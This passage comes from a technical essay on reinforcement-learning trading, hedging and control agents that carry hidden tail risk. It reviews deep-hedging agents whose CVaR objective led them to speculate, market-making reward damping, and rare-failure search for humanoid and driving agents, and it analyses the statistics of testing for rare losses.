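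The most likely cause of such a run is the hot stove effect, in which the best option gives low rewards the first few times and the learner rarely tries it again. More exploration thins the tail but raises average regret. Denrell and March had described a similar trade-off, in which protections against rejecting good options make the learner more likely to persist with poor ones.

Fan and Glynn's result supports one part of the drift argument, since optimizing for the average produced a rare, large loss. But human designers did the optimizing, and the loss was only the reward the learner missed by not choosing better options.

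### The four tests on cautious learners

The caution is learned, and it comes from the learning rule alone. In Haupt and Narayanan's work, changing only how the learner computes its averages removes the caution.

Whether the caution is harmful depends on the bet. It makes no difference on average when the safe and risky options pay equally well, it helps against the strategy that loses 150, and it hurts against the version that loses 50. When caution hurts, the learner has little data on the options it avoids, so the harm is hidden from it. An outside evaluator can easily find the harm by forcing the learner to try the neglected option more often.

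For a learner that survives its losses and remembers them, exposure to tail risk shrinks as optimization continues, whereas the last step of the drift argument predicts that it grows with each round. Under ε-greedy learning, the probability of choosing the losing strategy falls toward zero over time. Under Haupt and Narayanan's conditions, the same happens even to a risky option that is just as good as the safe one. This evidence doesn't contradict the argument's earlier steps, about judging and selecting agents on short records. But anyone who claims that exposure grows needs to explain what kept the loss from correcting the agent, such as a frozen policy or a developer who discarded the copies that had already suffered the loss.

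## Option-hedging agents that began to speculate

The ant robot took its risk because its training measured a rare loss badly. Training exposed neural networks that hedge options to large losses thousands of times, at the right frequency, but the networks have still taken on such losses because their score let gains offset them.

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on a set date. Suppose a share trades at 100 and a bank sells a call on it for 3.16, with a strike of 100. If the share ends at 100 or below, the holder lets the option lapse and the bank keeps the 3.16. If the share ends at 110, the bank owes 10 and loses 6.84. Hedging means trading other assets so that their gains cover what the bank owes. The bank can hedge this call by owning some of the shares.

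Delta hedging is the standard way to decide how many shares to hold. An option's delta is the amount its price moves when the share price moves by 1. It is near 0.5 for the call above, rises toward 1 as the share climbs well past the strike, and falls toward 0 as the share drops. The bank holds delta shares for each option it has sold and recalculates regularly, so it buys as the price rises and sells as it falls. The calculation treats the share as if it earned only the riskless interest rate on average, so it doesn't depend on whether the share is likely to go up.

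With continuous trading, no costs and constant volatility, delta hedging reproduces the option's payoff exactly. A market that allows this is "complete". *Deep kernel hedging* (Dupret, Hainaut and Motte, 2026) points out that real markets are typically incomplete because volatility changes and some assets are hard to trade. In such markets, delta hedging leaves an error.

### Deep hedging

Hans Buehler and three co-authors introduced deep hedging in 2019. It replaces the delta formula with a neural network that takes in the state of the market, such as the share price, its volatility and the time left, and outputs the number of shares to hold. The Japanese company Preferred Networks writes the hedger's final profit as

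P = −Z + Σ (δₜ ΔSₜ − c |Δδₜ| Sₜ)

where Z is the amount owed on the option, δₜ is the number of shares held at time t, ΔSₜ is the next change in the share price Sₜ, and c is the cost of trading. Developers simulate many price paths, let the network trade along each one, and adjust it to lower a risk measure of the final loss. A risk measure turns the whole distribution of outcomes into one number, and CVaR is a common choice.

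The method can handle trading costs and changing volatility, which the simple formula ignores, but it needs a lot of data. Dupret and colleagues warn that neural hedgers can be unstable and overfit, which is one reason to train them on simulated prices.

Unlike delta hedging, the network learns from simulated prices that move as the simulator's builders think real prices do, including any average rise. Finance papers call this rise "drift", but "trend" is used here to avoid confusion with a growing tail exposure.

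### Eight agents with eight levels of CVaR

In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) trained agents to hedge the call described above, with a share price and strike of 100, a life of 63 trading days and a price of 3.16. They simulated the share price with a GARCH model, in which volatility changes from day to day and rises more after a fall than after a gain. Fitting the model to S&P 500 data from January 2016 to December 2020 gave an upward trend of 0.06% a day, or about 15% a year.

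Each agent rebalanced daily and could borrow at most 100. François and colleagues trained each one on 400,000 simulated paths, in batches of 1,000, and tested it on 100,000 new ones. The agents minimized CVaR at different levels, and a higher level counts only the worse outcomes.

François and colleagues then subtracted the delta hedger's share position from the agent's. The difference, labeled "extra position" in the table, is itself a trading strategy that needs no starting money and contains whatever the agent did beyond delta hedging. A negative CVaR means a gain.

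| CVaR level | Agent's CVaR | Delta hedger's CVaR | Average profit of extra position | CVaR of extra position | R² between agent's and delta hedger's holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.918 | −0.550 | 1.372 | −1.306 | 0.003 |
| 20% | −1.575 | −0.319 | 1.371 | −0.807 | 0.003 |
| 50% | −0.614 | 0.177 | 1.370 | 0.071 | 0.003 |
| 85% | 1.505 | 1.634 | −0.039 | 1.208 | 0.773 |
| 90% | 2.055 | 2.183 | −0.225 | 1.599 | 0.816 |
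| 95% | 3.102 | 3.223 | −0.369 | 2.121 | 0.808 |

R² is the share of the variation in the agent's holdings explained by a linear fit to the delta hedger's holdings. It is practically zero at 50% and below. The rank correlation between the two sets of holdings is about −0.27, so these agents tended to hold slightly fewer shares when a hedger would have held more. François and colleagues conclude that the agents had mostly given up hedging. The extra position earned about 1.37 on average, more than 40% of the option's price, but its profit distribution had a very fat left tail of extreme losses.

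At 85% and above, the rank correlation is between 0.94 and 0.97, and the agents behaved like delta hedgers who made adjustments. Their extra position lost a little money on average. At 95% it worked like insurance, costing 0.369 per option and lowering CVaR by 0.121.

### Why a low level rewards a bet on rising shares

At the 1% level, the worst 99% of outcomes count equally, so a gain of 10 on one path cancels a loss of 10 on another, and minimizing the score is almost the same as maximizing average profit. At the 95% level, only the worst 5% of outcomes affect the score, so a gain on an ordinary path can't make up for a loss on a terrible one.

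With shares that rise on average, the simplest way to raise average profit is to own more of them. A rough calculation shows when this pays. If a bet's result follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, its CVaR is −m + k·s, where k depends only on the level. It is 0.03 at 1%, 0.35 at 20%, 0.80 at 50% and 2.06 at 95%. The option's price implies that the share's 63-day return has a standard deviation of about 7.9%. Its average return over those days, after interest and dividends, is about 3.7%. One extra share therefore has these scores:

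- at the 1% level, a CVaR of about −3.5
- at 20%, about −0.9
- at 50%, about +2.6
- at 95%, about +12.6

A bet improves on doing nothing if its CVaR is negative. This bet's CVaR stops being negative at a level a little under 30%, which agrees with the table, where the extra position's own CVaR is negative at 20% and positive at 50%.

François and colleagues call a strategy a statistical arbitrage if it needs no starting money and is less risky than doing nothing, according to the risk measure. Such a strategy can lose heavily, although the name suggests a safe profit. The extra position qualifies at 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. It narrowly fails at 50%, but they treat it as speculation there too, because its CVaR of 0.071 is tiny compared with its average profit.

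CVaR also doesn't limit the size of a bet. Doubling a position doubles its CVaR, so if a bet has a CVaR of −1, one ten times larger has a CVaR of −10. An agent that finds a bet with a negative CVaR should keep enlarging it until something else stops it, which in this experiment was the borrowing limit.

### The agent's position resembles a sold put

The agents at 50% and below have almost identical figures, with average profits between 1.370 and 1.372. This suggests that they all learned the same policy, most likely to borrow the full 100, buy as many shares as possible and keep them. With the borrowed 100 and the 3.16 from selling the option, an agent can buy 1.03 shares. This is an inference, because François and colleagues do not describe the holdings in this detail. But such a policy would earn between about 1.5 and 2 on average, depending on the simulated share's volatility, and the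 agent at the 1% level earned about 1.9.

Ignoring interest and dividends, a bank that sells the call and holds 1.03 shares ends up as follows:

| Share price after 63 days | Value of shares | Loan | Owed on option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 123.8 | 100 | 20 | +3.8 |
| 100 | 103.2 | 100 | 0 | +3.2 |
| 80 | 82.5 | 100 | 0 | −17.5 |

The gain is small and nearly fixed if the share price stays level or rises, and the loss grows the further the price falls. A sold put pays off in the same way. A delta hedger would have sold shares as the price fell to 80 and avoided most of the loss.

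Training on a simulated S&P 500 appears to have given the agents nearly the same exposure that Lo deliberately created by selling puts in the fund he invented, Capital Decimation Partners. The agents could trade only shares and cash, so their trading records, like those of Lo's second fund, would never have shown a sold put.

### The dispute over the trend

François and colleagues were testing a broader claim by Horikawa and Nakagawa (2024), in *ディープヘッジとデルタヘッジの関連性と統計的裁定戦略の活用* ("the relationship between deep hedging and delta hedging, and the use of statistical arbitrage strategies"). Horikawa and Nakagawa proved that a deep hedge is exactly the delta hedge plus a statistical arbitrage, assuming no interest or trading costs, an option that delta hedging can reproduce perfectly, and a single best statistical arbitrage.

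Horikawa and Nakagawa illustrated the result with a share with a trend of 5% a year and a volatility of 20%. The agent minimized the entropic risk measure, log E[exp(−θX)]/θ, where X is the profit and θ sets the aversion to risk. With θ = 1 and a share price of 1, the agent made money on average but had a large tail risk. A standard formula explains the size of its bet on the trend. An investor with this risk measure and nothing to hedge should hold trend/(θ × volatility²) in shares, which is 0.05/0.04 = 1.25. Hedging the option at the start takes about half a share, so the bet is more than twice the size of the hedge. When they raised the trend in steps from 0 to 20%, the gap between the deep hedge and the delta hedge widened.

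By the same formula, setting θ to 100 would shrink the bet to 0.0125, so the entropic measure as such isn't the cause. A developer who leaves θ at 1 without considering the units of profit has chosen an agent that is almost indifferent to risk.

Horikawa and Nakagawa also tried expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, at 50%. The deep hedge then stayed close to the delta hedge however strong the trend was, and they suggest that a developer who uses this measure may not need to estimate the trend. But François and colleagues found heavy speculation at that level. The results probably differ because delta hedging works better in one market than in the other. Horikawa and Nakagawa simulate a stock with constant volatility, so delta hedging leaves only small errors and an agent loses a lot of accuracy by abandoning it. In the GARCH market the errors are larger, so an agent loses less. If so,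 50% is not a safe setting in general, and developers would have to check for speculation in each market they simulate.

A different remedy is to take the trend out of the simulated market. Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Hedging*, noted that the S&P 500 had risen over the previous ten years, which gives a machine the impression that selling puts and owning shares is a winning strategy. An agent that trains on such data mixes a true hedge with a bet that has nothing to do with the option. Their method removes the bet in four steps:

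1. Build a market simulator from historical data.
2. Train an agent that has no option to hedge, so that everything it earns is speculation.
3. Give each simulated path a new weight, lower if that agent made money on it and higher if it lost.
4. Train the hedging agent on the reweighted paths.

After the third step, no strategy has a positive expected gain net of trading costs. Buehler and colleagues checked this with a simulator fitted to the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large European companies. A new agent that looked for profit in the reweighted market made gains clustered tightly around zero.

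Buehler and colleagues then trained two agents in a different simulator to hedge an option that pays a fixed sum if the index ends above a set level. The first trained on the original paths and the second on the reweighted ones. The first agent had a wider spread of profits and losses, but the two distributions matched after they subtracted the speculative part of its trading. When they changed the market slightly, in a direction chosen to hurt an agent that relied on the trend, the first agent's results became much worse, while the second agent's hardly changed.

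François and colleagues doubt that this method is enough. The 50% agent in their experiment speculated even though its extra position did not formally count as a statistical arbitrage, so removing every statistical arbitrage might leave such behaviour in place. But the two papers define the term differently. Buehler and colleagues count any strategy with a positive expected gain as a statistical arbitrage, and their reweighting removes all such strategies. The 50% agent's extra position earned 1.37 on average only because shares rose, so in a reweighted market it would carry the same kind of risk with no average profit.

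A drawback of the method is that some of the expected returns it removes are real. Options often sell for more than they pay out on average, and a hedger who needs to buy some can save money by knowing this.

### A follow-up with more safeguards

In *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) gave agents the harder task of hedging a straddle, which is a call and a put with the same strike. The agents could trade shares and a longer-dated call. Without trading costs, an agent that minimized CVaR at 95% had a CVaR of 0.514, compared with 1.927 for the benchmark, delta-gamma hedging, which extends delta hedging by also allowing for changes in delta itself.

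This time there was no sign of speculation. The difference between the agents' trading and the benchmark's had a CVaR between 1.58 and 1.78, depending on trading costs, whereas a statistical arbitrage requires a negative CVaR. The agents' positions in the hedging option were also almost uncorrelated with how cheap or expensive it was, with correlation coefficients between −0.001 and −0.006.

This doesn't show that a CVaR level of 95% is enough to prevent speculation, because the training included a second safeguard. François and colleagues added a penalty based on the probability that, at any point before the option expires, the portfolio falls short of the value of what the agent owes by more than the portfolio's starting value. They had seen earlier agents adopt doubling strategies, in which the agent keeps raising its exposure to win back a run of losses.

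Doubling bets after losses is a classic source of hidden tail risk, and even a high CVaR level may not catch it. Suppose an agent bets 1 on a fair coin, doubles its bet after each loss, and gives up after ten losses in a row. It gains 1 with probability 1,023/1,024 and otherwise loses 1,023. The true CVaR at 95% is a loss of 19, but about 38% of batches of 1,000 paths contain no run of ten losses, and in those batches the estimated CVaR is a gain of 1. A limit on the agent's running loss is more useful here, because shorter losing runs are much more common. After training with the penalty, fewer than 1 path in 4,000 broke the limit.

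François and colleagues also tested the agents on 296 straddles priced from real market data from 1996 to 2020, including the 2008 crash. The agents earned more than the benchmarks and had lower downside risk. However, the simulator used in training was fitted to the same 25 years, which weakens this evidence.

### Hedging agents and the four tests

The agents that speculated in the 2024 experiment learned their exposure. All the agents had the same network, training paths and borrowing limit, and differed only in the CVaR level. Those at 50% and below speculated, while those at 85% and above did not.

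The risk was barely hidden. Based on the volatility implied by the option's price, the simulated share ends below its starting price on roughly 30% of paths, or about 300 in each training batch, whereas the ant robot's batches might contain no damage at all. At the 1% level, the score also counts these losses almost in full, and a plot of the test results shows them. A manager who looked only at the score could still be misled, because −1.918 looks like a much better hedge than the delta hedger's −0.550.

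François and colleagues do not report how the position changed during training, so there is no evidence that it grew. The exposure depended on the objective, and the borrowing limit capped it. It could still grow if a bank regularly refitted its simulator, because several calm, rising years would raise the estimated trend. Horikawa and Nakagawa's results suggest that an agent with an entropic risk measure would then make a larger bet. Nobody seems to have tested this.

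The exposure earned an average of 1.37 per option, with every loss counted at its simulated frequency. It would still be a serious failure for a bank that wanted a hedge, which is why François and colleagues call it unsuitable in practice. The cause was a badly chosen objective, which more training data would not have fixed. The same problem arises more directly in agents rewarded on trading profit.

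The profit depends on the trend, though, which comes from a small sample. With daily moves of about 1%, five years of prices give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points a day, half the 0.06% trend that the simulator used. If shares earned no more than the riskless rate, the extra position would make no profit on average but would still risk large losses. The 400,000 training paths can't correct this error, because they all have the same trend.

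## Market-making and trading agents rewarded on profit

A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and to sell it at a slightly higher one. When both offers are accepted, it earns the gap between the two prices, called the spread. For example, a market maker that offers to buy 100 shares at 99.50 and sell 100 at 101.00 makes 150 if both orders go through. If only its buy order goes through, it owns 100 shares and gains or loses money as the price moves, until it sells them. The shares it holds (or owes, if it has sold more than it bought) are its inventory.

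An agent rewarded on profit can earn money by collecting spreads or by speculating, which means building up inventory and betting that the price will move in its favour. The hedging agents also speculated when their score let gains offset losses.

### What plain profit taught the agent

Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the market in ten European stocks from order records for January to August 2010. At each step their agent chose one of nine pairs of quotes or sold off its inventory at the market price. Each quote was for 1,000 shares, and inventory could not exceed 10,000 shares long or short. They trained the agent on about 120 days of data and tested it on 40 later days.

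At each step, the plain reward was the agent's profit from the spread plus its inventory multiplied by the change in the mid-price, the point halfway between the best buying and selling prices. With this reward, the agent made money on average on seven of the ten shares. But the standard deviation of its daily profit exceeded the average on all ten, and it regularly held a large inventory on one side of the market. Spooner and colleagues suggest that gains and losses on inventory were so large and variable that they obscured the steady income from spreads and made learning unstable. Noise also obscured a useful signal in the ant robot's training.

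### Damping the gains from inventory

The researchers tried two changes to the inventory part of the reward. Symmetric damping shrinks gains and losses alike, while asymmetric damping shrinks only the gains. At a damping factor of 0.6, an inventory gain of 1 counts as 0.4. Under asymmetric damping a loss of 1 still counts in full, so a fair bet that wins or loses 1 has an average reward of 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.3. Under symmetric damping the bet's average reward is still zero, so the agent has no reason to avoid it.

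The table gives average daily profit and its standard deviation for four of the shares. Profit is in units of 10,000 average market spreads.

| Share | Plain profit | Symmetric damping | Asymmetric damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | −12.45 ± 155.31 | −11.80 ± 214.15 | 13.88 ± 10.60 |
| Santander | 39.59 ± 255.68 | 27.38 ± 155.93 | 5.79 ± 13.24 |
| ING | −11.01 ± 343.28 | 90.05 ± 446.09 | −6.74 ± 68.80 |
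| GSK | 13.45 ± 29.91 | 30.04 ± 135.89 | 9.59 ± 10.72 |

Asymmetric damping lowered the standard deviation of profit on all ten shares. It raised average profit on five and lowered it on five, so it mainly made results steadier. When trading HSBC shares, the agent began to switch from large, one-sided inventories to small, balanced ones at a damping factor of about 0.1.

Spooner and colleagues' final agent combined asymmetric damping with a better description of the market. Its average inventory, ignoring sign, was between 1 and 229 shares, depending on the stock, compared with 4,684 to 8,865 for an older online-learning method. On Nokia, however, it lost an average of 5.28 a day, with a standard deviation of 33.42, despite holding only 31 shares on average.

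Damping also can't reveal a loss that is missing from the training data. If the strategy in the worked example goes 100 trials without its loss of 150, its damped score is still 0.4 per trial, which is higher than the safe option's 0.

Later researchers have generally kept some penalty for holding inventory. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) warns that an agent rewarded on profit alone tends to hold a large inventory and risks heavy losses when prices trend. It combines damping with a separate inventory penalty. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several rewards over 150 test sessions. The profit-only reward did much worse on both profit and inventory, but asymmetric damping also controlled inventory poorly, which conflicts with the 2018 result. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still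 penalizes the agent for inventory and forces it to sell anything above a fixed limit.

In *Market-making with reinforcement-learning (SAC)*, Bakshaev (2020) simulated prices with no trend, capped the size of each hedging trade, and added a penalty that grows exponentially with the position, all to keep the agent from speculating. Designers who expect speculation guard against it before training, so there are few records of how an unrestrained agent would behave.

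### A tail loss that depends on the market

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, studied a dealer who takes on clients' options and hedges them by trading the S&P 500 index. Each day the agent chose what fraction of the delta hedge to hold, from −0.2 to 2. Its reward was daily profit after trading costs, but it chose actions to improve the CVaR of its predicted results at the 95% level. Chen and colleagues trained it on 40-day windows of real market history from 1996 to 2017 and tested it on windows from 2018 to August 2023. They counted the most volatile 10% of windows as volatile.

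| Market during the window | Agent's tail loss (CVaR) | Delta hedger's tail loss | Agent compared with delta hedger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile, falling | 184.0 | 201.9 | 8.9% smaller |
| Calm, falling | 64.6 | 67.6 | 4.4% smaller |
| Volatile, rising | 134.6 | 122.5 | 9.9% larger |
| Calm, rising | 54.7 | 50.9 | 7.4% larger |
| All windows | 77.7 | 80.2 | 3.1% smaller |

The overall figure doesn't show the worse results in rising markets because CVaR averages only the worst 5% of all windows, and the largest losses came in volatile declines. Suppose a test has 1,000 windows, of which 50 are crashes that lose 200 each, and no other window loses more than 50. The overall tail loss is then 200. An agent that cuts the crash losses to 180 improves this figure by 10%, even if it makes every other loss 10% larger. The figure also depends on the mix of markets in the test. In a period of only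 rising markets, Chen and colleagues' agent would probably have looked worse than delta hedging.

The agent did worse in rising markets because it had learned to buy less of the index than a full hedge required when the clients' options would lose money in a rise. It did this especially after prices had fallen. The strategy cost 0.65 per window on average but made money in crashes, so it worked like insurance. That is close to the opposite of selling puts, although a sharp rally could still cause a large loss.

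The historical data seem to have produced this tilt. Agents trained on simulated prices with constant volatility did not develop it, and their tail loss was 1.0% larger than the delta hedger's. An agent trained on real price paths, with a formula to value the options, had about half the tilt and reduced the tail loss by 1.9%.

All five training runs beat delta hedging, but the gain is uncertain because all the test windows come from one stretch of history. When Chen and colleagues resampled that history in 63-day blocks, the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −2.1 to +8.1 points.

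### An agent penalized only for losing days

Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, trained agents to hedge one call option they owned on the S&P 500. To offset the call's losses, each agent sold some of the index short, a position that gains when the index falls. Its daily reward was 0.3 minus 20 times the size of that day's loss, or 0.3 if there was no loss.

This reward gives no credit for gains, so a profit tomorrow can't make up for a loss today. It penalizes losses in proportion to their size, so apart from a small effect of discounting, the agent is indifferent between losing 1.5 every day and losing 150 on one day in a hundred. The reward penalizes a rare loss that appears in the training data, but it does not make the agent especially averse to it.

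Zernikov trained a new agent for each test year from 2015 to 2023. Each year's agent sold less of the index, on average, than delta hedging required. A fall in the index usually raises expected volatility, which limits the drop in the call's price, so a full delta hedge is often too large. The agents had a better CVaR than delta hedging every year, but the difference was significant at the 5% level only in 2021.

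In 2022 the S&P 500 fell 19.9%, and expected volatility did little to support the call's price. On days when both the index and the call fell, the agent's hedge recovered 92% of the call's average loss, while delta hedging recovered about 101%. The agent's total reward was significantly worse that year. In 2023 the agent's variance was about 70% higher than the delta hedger's, mostly because the agent made extra gains when the index rose. An asymmetric reward ignores gains, so it can't capture this kind of variation.

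### Agents that can sell options

Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, warns that agents trained on average performance can look competitive and still suffer catastrophic losses. The paper presents this as motivation rather than a finding, and its experiments use synthetic markets. Apart from the earlier hedging agents whose position resembled a sold put, there seems to be no clear published case of an agent that was free to sell options or borrow and learned a strategy with negative skew.

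The language-model agent in *SOTA* (Xie and Liu, 2026) could have taken on hidden tail risk, since it chose among nine families of option strategies and could take either side of a trade. It traded options on nine large US companies and an S&P 500 fund, and returned 18.3% in a six-month test. It made money on only 29% of its trades, but the average win was 4.7 times the average loss, which is the opposite of negative skew. Fixed rules set the size of its positions, so it could not learn to increase its leverage. Its reward was the change in the logarithm of the portfolio's value, which makes losing everything infinitely bad.

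Wang, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026), in *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios*, sold straddles by a fixed rule and trained an agent to decide when to close them. If a straddle with a strike of 100 sells for 6, the seller gains 3 if the index ends at 103 and loses 14 if it ends at 80. The designers chose this exposure, and the agent could only end it early.

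Wang and colleagues first trained a network to imitate the best exits in past data, then improved it with reinforcement learning. Over 2024–2026, the final agent returned 37.5% on average across seven runs, compared with 35.6% for the network trained only by imitation and 0.18% for an agent that learned from scratch. The researchers say training from scratch is often unstable in markets where rare bad events dominate the rewards.

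*Reinforcement Learning and Deep Stochastic Optimal Control for Final Quadratic Hedging* (2024) comes closer to showing negative skew. As the share became more volatile, the paper's reinforcement-learning hedger made fewer large profits but still suffered large losses. That change came from different market conditions, though, not from more training.

### What trading papers report about losses

Skewness measures how lopsided a set of results is. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is negative when the most extreme results are losses. The worst loss is the largest loss in any one period or trade. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in a portfolio's value from a peak to a later low.

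The Sharpe ratio doesn't measure skew. In one version of the worked example, the strategy gains 1 with probability 99% and loses 50 with probability 1%. A second strategy loses 0.02 with probability 99% and gains 50.98 with probability 1%. Both have the same Sharpe ratio, because both have a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of about 5.1. But the first has a skewness of −9.8 and the second +9.8. Drawdown would reveal the difference if the loss of 50 occurred during the test.

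*Autonomous AI Agents for Option Hedging* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters to report the size of losses as well as their frequency. One of the paper's agents had the lowest chance of losing money in six of eight market settings, but in three of the eight, a standard pricing model had the smallest average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Some of these settings covered only 23 trading days, so the worst 5% was about one day.

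These five papers from 2026 measure risk as follows:

| Paper | Agent's task | Main measures of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and Liu | Choose option trades | Volatility, Sharpe ratio, maximum drawdown |
| Wang and colleagues | Close sold straddles | Volatility, Sharpe ratio, maximum drawdown, longest time below a previous peak |
| Chen and colleagues | Hedge clients' options | CVaR, split by type of market |
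| Zernikov | Hedge one call | CVaR, variance, variance of losses |
| Hu and colleagues | Hedge a sold call | CVaR, chance of a loss |

None of these papers lists skewness or the worst loss among its main measures. The three hedging papers report CVaR, while the two papers on trading for profit use Sharpe ratio and drawdown. The missing figures do not imply that the trading agents had negative skew, and *SOTA*'s record of wins and losses suggests otherwise.

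A list of the options an agent had sold would be more useful than its skewness, because the list shows the exposure even if no loss has occurred. Reporting skewness would not settle the question, because a six-month test can easily miss a rare loss, and the skewness from that test would not reflect it.

### Profit-seeking agents and the four tests

The market-making agents rewarded on plain profit learned to speculate, since changing only the reward made them hold much less inventory. Anyone who looked at their inventory or the spread of their daily profits could see the risk. Whether the speculation was harmful depends on the stock, as these agents earned more than those trained with asymmetric damping on half of the stocks. Spooner and colleagues do not report skewness, and a large inventory can produce a rare large gain as easily as a rare large loss.

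The evidence that agents' positions keep growing during training is weak. On HSBC, the undamped agent's rewards became more variable during training, but this could reflect unstable learning rather than a growing position, and its inventory was capped at 10,000 shares. Zernikov's agents allow a rough check because each was trained on more market history than the one before. The gap between their hedge and the delta hedge was 0.036 in 2015, 0.052 in 2020 and 0.019 in 2023, with no steady increase. However, each agent trained for the same number of episodes, so this comparison tests the effect of more data, not longer training.

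## Rare crashes of humanoid and driving agents

Researchers cannot rerun a market to look for a loss that a trading test missed, but they can run an agent in a simulator millions of times and count its failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this at DeepMind with a humanoid agent and a driving agent in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*.

The humanoid agent controls a simulated human body in MuJoCo, the simulator used for the ant robot, and only has to stay upright. Each episode starts in a random standing pose, and the agent earns more reward the higher it keeps its head. If the head drops below 0.7 metres, the episode ends with a large penalty. The driving agent steers a car in the racing game TORCS, on a new random track each episode. It earns reward for speed along the track, and hitting a wall ends the episode with a large penalty.

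Uesato and colleagues trained five agents per task for just under 300,000 episodes each. They then ran each agent for 5 million more episodes to measure how often it failed, and compared random testing with a search guided by a learned predictor of failure.

| Median (range over five agents) | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 1,000 (200–2,700) |
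| Episodes to find one failure, with the predictor | 33 (19–56) | 5 (3–11) |
| Reduction in episodes | 3,100 times | 198 times |
| Average time to find one failure, random testing | 77 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Average time to find one failure, with the predictor | 6 minutes | 1.1 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 70 minutes for the humanoid and 5 minutes for driving. Including that time, the search was still 61 times faster for the humanoid and 27 times faster for driving.

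A developer who tested the median humanoid for 10,000 random episodes would have a 91% chance of seeing no falls. Even 300,000 episodes, more than the agent was trained on, would leave a 6.5% chance of seeing none.

### What a flawless test can rule out

If an agent fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, we can rule out only failure rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

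| What a developer wants to show | Flawless trials needed |
|---|---|
| The strategy in the worked example at least breaks even (loss rate below 0.66%) | about 450 |
| A driving agent crashes less than once in 1,000 episodes | 3,000 |
| A humanoid falls less than once in 110,000 episodes | 330,000 |
| A car crashes less than once in 100 million miles | 300 million miles |

The last row comes from an example by Uesato and colleagues, in which a company decides that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. They write that the company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident in the car. But a car that crashes at exactly the break-even rate has a 37% chance of completing that distance without a crash, so the rule of three gives 300 million miles instead. Their appendix also mistakenly puts the chance of a flawless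 record after 2/p trials at more than 50%, while its own formula gives 13.5%.

Measuring a failure rate takes many more trials than ruling one out. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the number as (1 − μ)/(με²), where μ is the failure rate and ε is the acceptable error as a fraction of μ. This is the formula Lo applied to rare market events, with the error written as a proportion. Estimating the humanoid's rate to within about 10% would take 11 million episodes. The same precision for a failure rate of one in a billion would take 100 billion.

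These calculations assume that the trials resemble real use and that the agent stays the same. If a developer changes the agent, its earlier flawless trials are weaker evidence about the new version.

### A predictor that learns from weaker agents

The obvious way to predict falls is to record the trained agent falling many times and train a network on those examples. But the humanoid falls so rarely that collecting them would take far longer than its training. Uesato and colleagues used the falls of earlier versions of the same agent instead, since these fell more often and in related ways. The method works as follows for the humanoid:

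1. During training, record each episode's starting pose, how far training has progressed, how much random noise the agent is adding to its actions, and whether it falls.
2. Discard the early part of training, when the agent falls very often, and keep the last 200,000 episodes.
3. Train a network on these records to predict the chance of a fall.
4. Draw 10,000 new starting poses at random, and run the agent from the pose with the highest predicted risk.
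5. Repeat the fourth step until the agent falls.

A simplified model shows why the old falls help. Suppose the chance of a fall is the pose's difficulty multiplied by the agent's weakness. If an earlier version was 100 times weaker, it gives the network 100 times as many falls for learning which poses are difficult. The network's estimate of the current agent's weakness may be far off, but the search only needs the network to rank the poses correctly.

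Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which restarts the agent from every pose that made it fall during training. It took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall. But one of the five humanoids had learned to handle all of those poses and could still fall from others, so the search switched to random testing and needed 220,000 episodes.

### Estimating the failure rate and choosing an agent

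The predictor can also help estimate how often an agent fails, through importance sampling. Suppose 1% of tracks are hard, and a driving agent crashes on 10% of the hard tracks and never on the others. Its true crash rate is 0.1%, and 100 random tests will probably contain no crash. If the tester makes half of the 100 tracks hard, the agent will crash about five times. Hard tracks then come up 50 times as often as in random testing, so each crash counts as 1/50 of a crash. Five crashes therefore count as 0.1 crashes in 100 tests, which gives an estimate of 0.1%.

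Uesato and colleagues used the predictor to decide which starting conditions to test more often. They measured how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. For driving, this took 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 with random testing. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 with the predictor and 510,000 with random testing. The reduction is much smaller than in the search for a single failure, because a good estimate has to cover all the ways an agent can fail. If the predictor assigns a low risk to a pose that does cause falls, the estimate will often be too low.

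Random testing is also a poor way to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues tried to find the most reliable of 50 versions of a humanoid, taken from different points in its training. After random testing, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so a developer would have had to choose among them blindly. Testing with the predictor quickly exposed the weak versions, and the version chosen that way was more than three times as reliable.

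In the drift argument, selection favours the dangerous policy because it outscores the safe one as long as no rare failure occurs. But a humanoid doesn't score higher by being close to falling, so picking blindly among 36 flawless versions can produce a bad choice but doesn't favour the worse ones.

### Why the humanoid's falls are not drift

The humanoid's falls meet the criterion for hidden risk more clearly than any earlier case here. The agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a developer could test it for as long as it was trained and still see no falls.

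The falls do not count as a learned or growing risk. An untrained humanoid falls all the time, and training had removed most of those falls but not yet all of them. The ant robot, by contrast, acquired its risk by learning to run faster.

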